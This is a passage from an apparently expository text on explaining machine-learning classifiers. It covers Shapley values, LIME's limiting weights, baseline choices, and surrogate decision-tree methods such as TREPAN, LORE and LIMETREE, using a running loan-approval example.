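Mittelstadt and colleagues use the bee example again to illustrate features that depend on each other. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee would accept that it is a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. It is then unclear whether the belief depends wholly on legs, wholly on wings, or weakly on both.

We can treat the person as a classifier that outputs 1 for "not a spider". Each feature, legs or wings, is on if it has the bee's value and off if it has the spider's. The output is 1 unless both features are off, so this is a logical OR. Starting from the bee, switching off either feature alone changes nothing, so each gets a weight of zero, even though together they determine the output. Starting from the spider, the first feature switched on gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a weight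 of 0.5. If the person were instead telling bees from flies, with a fly as the baseline, wings would get all the credit, since both insects have six legs.

The Shapley values are therefore the same for this OR as for the loan classifier's AND. They would also be 0.5 each for a classifier that adds half a point per feature. An applicant who sees only those two numbers can't tell whether both features were necessary, either was enough, or each contributed independently.

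### What LIME's weights converge to

Because LIME creates its copies at random, two runs on the same case give somewhat different weights. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the values that the weights approach as the number of copies grows. They began with a simplified version of LIME for tabular data and a linear classifier as the target. In that setting, each weight approaches a value proportional to the classifier's partial derivative with respect to that feature, so features that the classifier ignores get zero.

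However, the factor of proportionality can differ between features. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the weights were 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. Reducing the bandwidth (the width of the distance weighting) from 1 to 0.53 made the weight of x₂ vanish. There is also a proof that the surrogate's output at the case itself generally differs from the classifier's, even with unlimited copies.

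In a follow-up, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the software as people actually use it. By default it cuts each feature into four ranges holding equal numbers of training cases, and draws a range for every feature of every copy at random. When the bandwidth is wide, the weight of feature j converges to

φⱼ = (average score with feature j in the case's range) − (average score with feature j in any other range)

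where the averages run over all ranges of the other features. The default bandwidth is fairly wide. A copy that differs from the case in every feature still gets 51% of the weight of a copy that differs in none, so for tables this "local" method takes in much of the input space.

Features that the classifier doesn't use still get a weight of zero under the default settings. But all cases in the same ranges get the same weights even if their scores differ, and other results are misleading. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a case near the middle of the data for a linear classifier whose feature values were spread evenly between −10 and 10. The weights were ordinary when each feature was divided into four ranges, but dropped to nearly zero when it was divided into five. The case then fell into the central range, where the average score equals the average over the other four.

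Garreau and von Luxburg also found that a feature can get a large weight where the classifier is completely flat. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 500 gets a score of 0.0025, and no income would raise it noticeably. If applicants are spread evenly over incomes up to 60,000 and savings up to 4,000, default LIME still gives income a weight of about +0.3, because high earners get higher scores on average. The weight describes applicants in general, but this applicant could easily misread it as an explanation of their own rejection. Garreau and von Luxburg call such artefacts undesirable, but expect them to be less visible when there are many features.

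The sign of a weight can also depend on the bandwidth. In one restaurant review, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" counted against the predicted class at a bandwidth of 0.1 and for it above 0.2. The default for text is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide bandwidth to avoid these sign changes, but this makes the explanation less local.

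LIME finds the right words when the text classifier is simple. Mardaoui and Garreau tested one that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave those three words large weights and all others weights near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau's proof that the weights converge requires a number of copies that includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), which is about 10^69 at the default bandwidth ν. In their experiments, the usual 5,000 copies were enough to match the predicted values.

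*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the classifier is smooth, an image patch's weight is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Someone with access to such a classifier's internals could therefore get a similar map by adding up these gradients, without thousands of queries.

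## What should replace a feature that is switched off?

All of applicant A's weights so far depend on replacement values that someone chose outside the classifier. Switching savings off meant setting them to zero, and switching income off meant setting it to 10,000. A program can delete a word from an email, but a loan classifier needs a figure for salary, so the only way to remove one salary is to substitute another, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out.

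Many people replace a switched-off feature with zero. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give the example of a medical classifier that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A level of zero would be fatal, so it doesn't mean "unknown". Integrated gradients has a further problem. It multiplies each feature's summed gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a patient whose blood sugar was zero would get an importance of zero for it.

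Replacing a feature with zero also makes the weights depend on how the data is coded. If the records use 0 for men and 1 for women, switching off sex for a man leaves his value unchanged, so sex gets no weight for any man, however much the classifier relies on it. The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that using the average value avoids this, although the average of zeros and ones is a value no person has. It also warns that a neutral baseline may not exist.

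The table gives A's Shapley values for four ways of switching features off. The last row averages over applicants spread evenly across incomes up to 60,000 and savings up to 4,000.

| What replaces A's values | Savings | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1, savings 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Income 1, savings 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Income 1, savings 3 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A random applicant's values | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

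The classifier is the same in every row. Someone with 3,000 in savings already meets the savings requirement, so nearly all of the difference between that person's score and A's comes from income. Each row is correct for its own baseline. But if the bank reported 0.009 for savings without mentioning the baseline, A would probably conclude that savings hardly matter, even though A would lose the loan without them.

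### Replacing parts of an image

Using any fixed colour as an image's baseline hides the importance of pixels of that colour. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that with a grey baseline, grey pixels appear to have no effect. Sturmfels and colleagues show that in a photograph of a killer whale, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no importance to the black parts of the whale. Blurring the image instead keeps the colours and removes fine detail, so it looks as if the classifier used only texture.

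Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives but didn't settle on a best one. Replacing each pixel with the value farthest from its own avoids the blind spot, but the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so they averaged over many noise images. They also averaged over photographs from the training data. To compare the maps, they removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Noise, training photographs and blurring all did well, and blurring did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. The test needs its own baseline to replace the removed pixels, and methods that use the same baseline seem to have an advantage.

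In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of test with 11 baselines and found that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the baseline. They proved that this happens even for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, so pixels are best ranked by the gradient times the pixel's value. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score by the weight times the noise, so pixels are best ranked by the gradient alone.

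They also found a trade-off among the usual baselines. The more thoroughly a baseline removed information, the less the image resembled anything the network had seen in training. Filling the gap with realistic scenery doesn't solve this, because it can put the information back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that repaints the background will paint more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline image for each network, chosen so that the network's last layer receives values close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but maps for different networks no longer share a baseline.

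By default, LIME switches off a patch of a photograph by covering it with the patch's own average colour. Sokol and Flach took a picture that a network classed as an Eskimo dog with 84% probability, divided it into 11 patches and covered all but one. The probability fell to 15% when they used black but only to 78% when they used average colours, so covering patches with their average colours had hardly changed the prediction. The same weakness appeared across a large set of photographs, and it was worse with smaller patches, which are often nearly uniform in colour already. The average colour of a patch of snow looks like snow, so LIME could easily miss a classifier's reliance on a snowy background.

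### Marginal and conditional replacement

For tables, the main alternative to a fixed baseline is to fill in values from real records and average the resulting scores. If A's savings are off, marginal replacement draws savings from all applicants, while conditional replacement draws them only from applicants who earn about what A does. Writing S for the features that remain on, the two versions are

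marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all records

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from records that match x on S

Some researchers call these two approaches interventional and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold. They give the same result when the features are independent, which is seldom the case.

Suppose a classifier gives applicants a score of 1 if they have savings and 0 if they don't, whether or not they own a home. Half the applicants have both savings and a home, and the other half have neither. An applicant who has both gets a score of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two features. Marginal replacement gives all of it to savings, but to do so it has to score combinations that no applicant has, such as savings without a home.

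Conditional replacement never creates unrealistic combinations of features, but it can give credit to a feature the classifier doesn't use. If the classifier uses only savings, and every applicant who owns a home has savings, then learning only that an applicant owns a home raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Home ownership therefore adds 0.5 if it comes before savings and nothing if it comes after. Its credit is the average of the two, 0.25, which is half of the total.

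*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of this form to argue for marginal replacement. Its main argument is that the values fed into a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find out what one value contributes, we should therefore set it, as in an experiment, and draw the others from their usual distribution without adjusting them to the value we set. Lundberg and Lee had defined their Shapley values with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think marginal replacement should have been the definition.

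The best evidence for conditional replacement comes from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), which reports a test with a known answer. The researchers generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In an outlier, the first five features did not match the other fifteen. The researchers trained a program that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five largest Shapley values. Marginal replacement failed for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement can combine parts of two normal cases into a new outlier, so many of the inputs meant to represent normal cases were outliers.

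Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both versions. If a person's other features reveal their sex, a network can stop using sex as an input and its predictions can still differ between men and women as much as before.

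Someone could deliberately hide a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature by changing how it behaves on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers did this to classifiers that relied only on a feature such as race. Marginal Shapley values then gave that feature no weight, although it still determined the decisions about real people.

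This is a serious objection to relying on marginal values in an audit. But a conditional value isn't proof of discrimination either, because a feature can get credit just for being correlated with one that the classifier uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it got credit even though it wasn't one of the model's inputs.

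Chen and colleagues hold that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they set loan applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the largest Shapley values. Ordering the features by marginal values reduced the predicted risk of default much more than ordering them by conditional values. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. Marginal values still suit this purpose, since applicants can't improve their chances by changing a feature the classifier ignores.

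In the other experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did, because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. However, marginal values did about as well with a different model that spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours.

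Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out because there are rarely enough matching records. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi show that the results are very sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case where no two applicants share a value on any feature, each feature alone identifies the applicant, so every feature gets the same credit whatever the classifier does. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to estimate the missing distributions with large pretrained networks, and describes conditional values as standard. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

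For describing a classifier, as opposed to the people it classifies, Janzing and colleagues seem to me to have the better argument in principle.

 Marginal values are only as good as the classifier's behaviour on made-up inputs, however, so it matters how strange those inputs are.

### How unrealistic the altered inputs are

When Burger added random noise to five numerical features in US census records, 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. If both values start at zero, noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't help.

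LIME's own generator did better on a different set of six features, producing impossible values in only 0.2% of its records. But a detector for unusual records flagged 36% of the generated records, compared with 10% of real ones.

Burger then fitted LIME's linear model twice for each of 250 people, once to the generator's records and once to real records of similar people. The most important feature differed in 90% of cases. On nearby real people, the linear model's average squared error was 0.017 when fitted to the generator's records and 0.006 when fitted to real ones. Unrealistic combinations may not be the main cause of these differences, because the generator's records also cover a wider range than the real ones. When Burger shuffled the values within each column of the real records, which breaks the links between features, the error barely changed. The most important feature changed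 in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he drew the real records again without shuffling. Two surrogates can therefore match the classifier about equally well and disagree about which feature matters most.

### LIME's bins

Burger turned off LIME's default setting, which divides each numerical feature into four ranges, or bins. With bins, the baseline for a feature is any value outside the case's own bin, which groups much lower values with much higher ones.

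The bins also don't depend on the classifier. If three-quarters of loan applicants have savings below 1,500, the top bin starts at 1,500. A's savings then count as on for people with 4,000 and also for people with 1,600, whom the classifier rejects.

Sokol and Flach show that when ordinary least squares fits the linear model, the weights depend only on how many sampled points fall into each combination of on and off features, and on the classifier's average score there. Two different ways of dividing the features into bins can therefore produce identical weights, and anyone who controls the sample can change the weights without changing the classifier. They also conclude that using more than three bins per feature brings little benefit, because the bin edges that matter most are the ones on either side of the case being explained.

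They recommend using a decision tree to choose the cuts, since a tree places them where the output changes. For the loan classifier, the cuts would be close to an income of 30,000 and savings of 2,000. On four public datasets, trees produced fewer regions than LIME's bins, and the outcomes within those regions were more uniform. For house prices, a tree with 80 leaves did better than 441 regions made from four bins per feature. The comparison used the true outcomes in place of a classifier's outputs, and the trees had an advantage because those outcomes were used to choose their cuts.

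Each leaf of such a tree can also hold the classifier's typical output for its region. Sokol and Flach therefore suggest using the tree itself as the surrogate, without adding a linear model.

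## How is a decision tree grown to imitate a classifier?

CART and C4.5, the standard programs for learning decision trees, can grow a surrogate when trained on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about such trees, does this for a neural network in a few lines of code. The more elaborate methods also use the classifier to label inputs that were never recorded.

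### Choosing the questions

A tree-growing program starts with all the cases in one group. It tries every question of the form "is this feature at least t?" and keeps the one that best separates the outputs. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and so on. CART usually measures separation by Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − Σ p_y²

where p_y is the share of the group with output y. The impurity is 0 if every case in the group has the same output, and 0.5 if two outputs are equally common.

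Suppose the loan classifier's applicants are spread evenly over incomes up to 60,000 and savings up to 4,000. If we ignore the rounded corner of its boundary, the classifier approves a quarter of them, so the impurity at the start is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. The table shows the effect of four possible first questions.

| First question | Approved among "no" | Approved among "yes" | Average impurity afterwards |
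|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 20,000? | 0% | 37.5% | 0.31 |
| Income at least 30,000? | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Income at least 40,000? | 12.5% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Savings at least 2,000? | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

Two questions tie for first place. Suppose the program picks income. The classifier rejects everyone who earns less than 30,000, so that group becomes a leaf. Among the others, asking whether savings are at least 2,000 separates the approved applicants from the rejected ones perfectly. The finished tree has two questions and three leaves:

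- income below 30,000: reject
- income at least 30,000, savings below 2,000: reject
- income at least 30,000, savings at least 2,000: approve

This is the AND that no linear model in income and savings can express. If the program had split on savings first, the tree would look different but make the same decisions.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best question now without considering what later questions could do. This can fail. Suppose another bank approves applicants who have either a high income or high savings, but not both, and that half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have high savings. Then every possible first question leaves both groups half approved, so none lowers the impurity, although a tree with three questions would match the classifier exactly. Practical programs are greedy anyway because finding the best tree is NP-complete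 (*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, 2025), which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Exact algorithms do exist and have improved.

### TREPAN

Ordinary tree growing has less data for choosing each successive question. If a bank has records of 1,000 applicants and each question splits its group in half, a group contains only about 31 applicants after five questions. With so few examples, the program often chooses questions that fit chance patterns in the sample. Someone who can query the classifier can avoid this problem by inventing as many applicants as they like and getting the classifier's decision on each.

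Craven and Shavlik (1996) built this idea into a program called TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN first has the neural network label its own training examples. It also estimates how each feature's values are distributed in the training data, so that it can generate new inputs.

TREPAN then grows the tree one question at a time. If a group has fewer than 1,000 cases, TREPAN generates enough new ones to reach that number before it chooses the group's question. Each new case must match the answers that lead to that group. To choose a question for applicants who earn at least 30,000, for instance, TREPAN generates only applicants who earn that much, and the network labels them. Even the lowest questions in the tree are therefore based on at least 1,000 cases.

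Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead always expands the group with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that end up in the group, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. In the loan example, half the applicants reach each group after the income question. The tree is right about all the low earners, so their group scores 0. It is right about only half of the high earners, so theirs scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and comes next. If someone stops the program early, the questions it has already asked are the ones that seemed to offer the most room for improvement.

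TREPAN can also use more complex questions than CART. An "m-of-n" question has n conditions and is answered yes if at least m of them hold. TREPAN first finds the best simple question, then tries adding conditions one at a time, either leaving m as it is or raising it by one, and keeps the changes that improve the separation. For example, adding a condition to "income at least 30,000" and raising m to 2 can give "income at least 30,000 and savings at least 2,000", so a single question could reproduce the whole loan tree. These questions make trees shorter, but one like "at least 3 of these 7" is harder to follow than a simple question.

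A group becomes a leaf once enough queries have shown, with high confidence, that the network gives nearly all its members the same class. The user can also limit the number of questions in the tree. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 and tested TREPAN on four datasets, measuring accuracy and fidelity on held-out cases.

| Dataset | Features | Cases | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
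|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The C4.5 trees learned from the true labels. The TREPAN trees were more accurate on every dataset, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the average TREPAN tree had 10 questions and the average C4.5 tree had 155.

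The trees were less impressive as imitations. The promoter tree's predictions differed from its network's in about one case in seven, and they matched the correct class slightly more often than they matched the network's prediction. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer.

### The extraction method of Bastani, Kim and Bastani

TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, so it can generate a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, reduce this problem by fitting a single distribution, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, to all the features of the training inputs together. One cluster might contain young applicants with low incomes and savings, and another older applicants with more of both. Features vary independently within a cluster,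 so the mixture captures links between features only roughly.

The tree then grows greedily. For a group of inputs defined by conditions C, let

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

This is the Gini impurity from before, multiplied by the share of inputs that fall in the group. The gain from asking whether feature i is at most t is

gain = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t)

At each step, the program splits the leaf with the largest gain. It stops when the tree reaches a chosen size or when no question has a positive gain.

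The program can't compute these probabilities exactly, because it can only query the classifier. It estimates them from n fresh inputs at each leaf. Bastani and colleagues sample only inputs that reach the leaf, because drawing from the whole distribution and discarding the rest would waste 999 of every thousand draws at a leaf that receives one input in a thousand. They can do this because the conditions on a path only set a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The program first picks a cluster, with a probability that depends on the cluster's size and on how much of it lies within the limits. It then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits.

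Let T* be the tree that this greedy procedure would grow if it knew all the probabilities exactly. They prove that for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of samples n for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The proof assumes that the input distribution is smooth and bounded, and that no two questions tie for the best gain.

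The theorem shows only that the extracted tree approaches T*, which may still be a bad imitation of the classifier. More samples can't make up for a tree that is too small, or for a greedy choice that turns out badly later. The "inputs" in the theorem are also drawn from the fitted mixture, which may not resemble real cases. And the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. In one test, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same classifier and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples per question, 52% of the corresponding questions were identical, and with 20,000 still only 67% were.

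They compared the method with CART trained on the classifier's outputs for only the original training cases, which isolates the benefit of generating new inputs. For classifiers, they measured fidelity with the F₁ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Cases | Target classifier | Fidelity of extracted tree | Fidelity of CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
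| Breast cancer | 569 | random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees did better in every case, as they also did for models that predict numbers or control simple machines. Most of the margins are small. The largest is for the random forest trained on only 97 patients, where one would expect extra data to help most.

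A tree can reveal effects that one weight per feature would hide. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree gave a low risk to anyone who had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and a high risk to the rest. They confirmed that the forest did the same. A physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. Anyone who used the forest to decide who needs preventive care would have wrongly passed over these patients. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important features, because the effect exists only in this subgroup.

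In a shorter version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues also report a seven-node tree that imitates a program for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree pushes the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071, which is an AND like the loan classifier's. Used as the controller, it earned an estimated reward of 152, compared with 200 for the original program.

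Both TREPAN and this method treat the classifier as a black box. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that, in theory, an algorithm that reads a network's internal values can recover a suitable tree faster than the best known algorithms that use only data or queries, if those values encode the tree's paths.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced yes/no questions with gradual ones. At question i, an input x takes the right-hand branch with probability

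pᵢ(x) = s(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where s is the logistic function from the loan classifier. The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned, and x·wᵢ is the weighted sum of all the features. A larger β makes the question sharper, closer to a plain yes or no. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

The loan classifier is already a soft tree. The first question uses only income, with β = 4 and an offset of −3, so the probability of "yes" is s(4(income − 3)). The second uses only savings, with β = 4 and an offset of −2. The probability of passing both is s(4(income − 3)) × s(4(savings − 2)), which is exactly the classifier's score, so the tree also reproduces the rounded corner.

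Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all the questions at once. The user fixes the size of the tree beforehand, and nothing is chosen greedily. For an input with target probabilities T_k, training minimises

Σ over leaves ℓ of P_ℓ(x) × [−Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk]

where P_ℓ is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ and Q_ℓk is the probability that this leaf gives to class k. The part in brackets is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the leaf's probabilities equal the targets. Leaves that the input is unlikely to reach hardly count.

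Early in training, a question could start sending almost everything down one branch. Saturation then left the gradient close to zero, so training stopped improving the question. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches and made it weaker further down the tree, where an uneven split may be right.

The targets T_k combined the network's probabilities with the true labels. If the network gives an image 90% for "3" and 9% for "8", the tree learns that this particular 3 looks rather like an 8. The results on three datasets were:

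| Dataset | Depth of tree | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with the network's probabilities | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 positions | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

All of these figures measure accuracy against the true labels. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the tree agrees with the network, because they meant the tree to replace the network. The results are encouraging for that purpose, at least on the digits. They are much weaker evidence of whether the tree would explain the network. On the letters, the two must disagree often, since their accuracies are 15 points apart.

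The questions are also harder to read than "income at least 30,000", because each one is a linear model over every pixel. Frosst and Hinton display the weights as images, and some of these make sense. One question separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two gaps that, if closed, would turn a 3 into an 8. In Connect 4, the first question separates games played near the edges of the board from those played in the centre.

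Frosst and Hinton explain a decision by following only the most probable path, because averaging over all leaves would involve every question in the tree. The most probable path can give a different answer from the average. An applicant with an income of 31,500 and savings of 2,150 passes each question of the soft loan tree with probability 0.646. The three leaves then have probabilities of 0.35 (income too low), 0.23 (savings too low) and 0.42 (approve). The most probable leaf is "approve", but the classifier rejects this applicant because 0.42 is below 0.5. Frosst and Hinton found that using the most probable leaf reduced their trees' accuracy only slightly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaced the linear model in LIME with neural decision trees.

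### LORE

A tree can also cover just the neighbourhood of one case. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, a method that does this for tabular data. LORE generates the neighbourhood, grows a tree on it, and takes the explanation from its branches.

A random neighbourhood may contain hardly any cases with the opposite decision, and a tree can't learn a boundary from one side only. LORE therefore uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to build two equally large groups of neighbours. For the group with the same decision as case x, it looks for inputs z that score highly on

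fitness(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. High scores go to inputs that are close to x and get the same decision, but aren't x itself. For the other group, the first bracket becomes f(z) ≠ f(x). The search starts from copies of x. In each of ten generations it keeps the fittest inputs, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces some values with random ones. The result is a set of about 1,000 neighbours that lie densely around the decision boundary near x.

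Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the last step with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and was denied a loan. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "age at most 25, job is clerk, income at most 900: deny". Four other branches end in "grant":

| Branch that ends in "grant" | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age 18 to 25, other job | 1 |
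| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE presents the branches with the fewest failed conditions as counterfactual explanations. The clerk would have got the loan with an income above 900, or with a different job. Counting conditions is a crude measure of effort, since a small raise and a change of career each count as one condition.

The same procedure works on the two-question loan tree. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 500 ends up in the leaf for enough income but too little savings. The only branch that leads to approval requires savings of at least 2,000, so the advice is to raise savings to at least that amount. For the same applicant, default LIME misleadingly gave income a positive weight.

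The advice is nearly right. With savings of exactly 2,000, the applicant's score is 0.4998, and the classifier still says no.

Such near misses seem to be common. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on census, reoffending and credit data with three kinds of classifier. For each case, they made the smallest change that would reverse the tree's decision, then checked whether the classifier agreed with the tree about the changed case. It agreed only 59% of the time, and other ways of generating neighbours did worse, at 35% to 50%. The disagreements probably arise because the smallest change stops just past the tree's cut-off, where a slight error in the cut-off is enough to give the wrong answer. Anyone giving this kind of advice should run the changed case through the classifier first, which takes a single query.

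The other results look much better. On average, the tree scored 0.993 for agreement with the classifier on the neighbours, but it had learned from those same neighbours, which inflates the score. The tree also matched the classifier's decision on the case being explained 96% of the time, so about one explanation in 26 was for a decision the classifier hadn't made.

Bobek and Nalepa (2024), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, object to the generated neighbours. They show that trees like LORE's can contain "phantom branches", which rest entirely on generated inputs in regions where no real cases exist. A counterfactual from such a branch may describe a person who couldn't exist. Bobek and Nalepa also note that trees handle linear boundaries badly. If a bank required income and savings to add up to a certain amount, a linear model would capture the rule with two weights, while a tree whose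 questions each test one feature would have to approximate the sloping boundary with steps. LUX mostly uses real cases and allows questions that combine features.

### LIMETREE

*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) keeps LIME's on/off features but replaces the linear model with a tree. For a photograph, the tree splits on questions such as "is patch 8 visible?"

Their main aim is to explain several classes together. In one example, a network looks at a photograph of a dog with a ball and gives "tennis ball" 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. LIME would fit a separate linear model for each class, and nothing guarantees that the three fit together. LIMETREE grows one tree in which every leaf holds a number for each class. To choose the questions, it adds up the squared errors over all the classes:

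error = weighted average over altered images of ½ Σ_c (f_c − g_c)²

Here f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the network and the tree give to class c, and the weights favour images with few patches covered, as in LIME. The factor ½ keeps the error between 0 and 1, because two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in squared terms. (With a single class, LIMETREE leaves it out.)

For the dog photograph, the first split tests whether the patch with the ball is visible. If it is, the prediction is "tennis ball". If not, a tree with two levels then tests whether the patch with the dog's face is visible. It slightly favours "golden retriever" if the face is visible and "Labrador retriever" if it is covered. But these predictions are averages. The photograph is divided into eight patches, so each of those two leaves covers 64 combinations of the other six. When only the ball is covered,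 the network itself gives "golden retriever" a probability of 97%.

A larger tree can remove this error. With d on/off features, a complete tree of depth d has one leaf for each of the 2^d combinations. If each leaf holds the classifier's output for its combination, the tree matches the classifier on all of them. For applicant A and a fixed baseline, such a tree matches the classifier on all four combinations instead of three.

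This guarantee requires that the classifier always give the same output for the same input, and that every combination correspond to exactly one input. The second requirement is met for texts with deleted words and for images with patches painted black. It fails for tables whose values LIME has divided into ranges, because "savings off" can then mean many different amounts, and a leaf can hold only one output for all of them. The guarantee also covers only the altered versions of one case, such as a single photograph.

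Sokol and Flach offer a compromise for smaller trees. They give each leaf the classifier's output for the combination in that leaf with the fewest features turned off. The rules and counterfactuals from the branches are exactly right for those combinations, but not necessarily for the others in the leaf.

In tests on three sets of photographs, trees limited to about two-thirds of the full depth had much smaller errors than LIME. For the top three classes, their average error was 0.005 on one set, compared with 0.027 for LIME, and 0.022 on another, compared with 0.069. Complete trees had no error. Sokol and Flach describe the limited trees as having better fidelity at two-thirds of LIME's complexity, but they compare the depth of a tree with the number of weights in a linear model. With eight patches, a tree of depth five can have 32 leaves, while LIME has eight weights per class. On tables,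 relabelling the leaves made the error larger. For a dataset of wines, the error for the top class was 0.55 with relabelling and less than 0.01 without it, compared with 0.03 for LIME.

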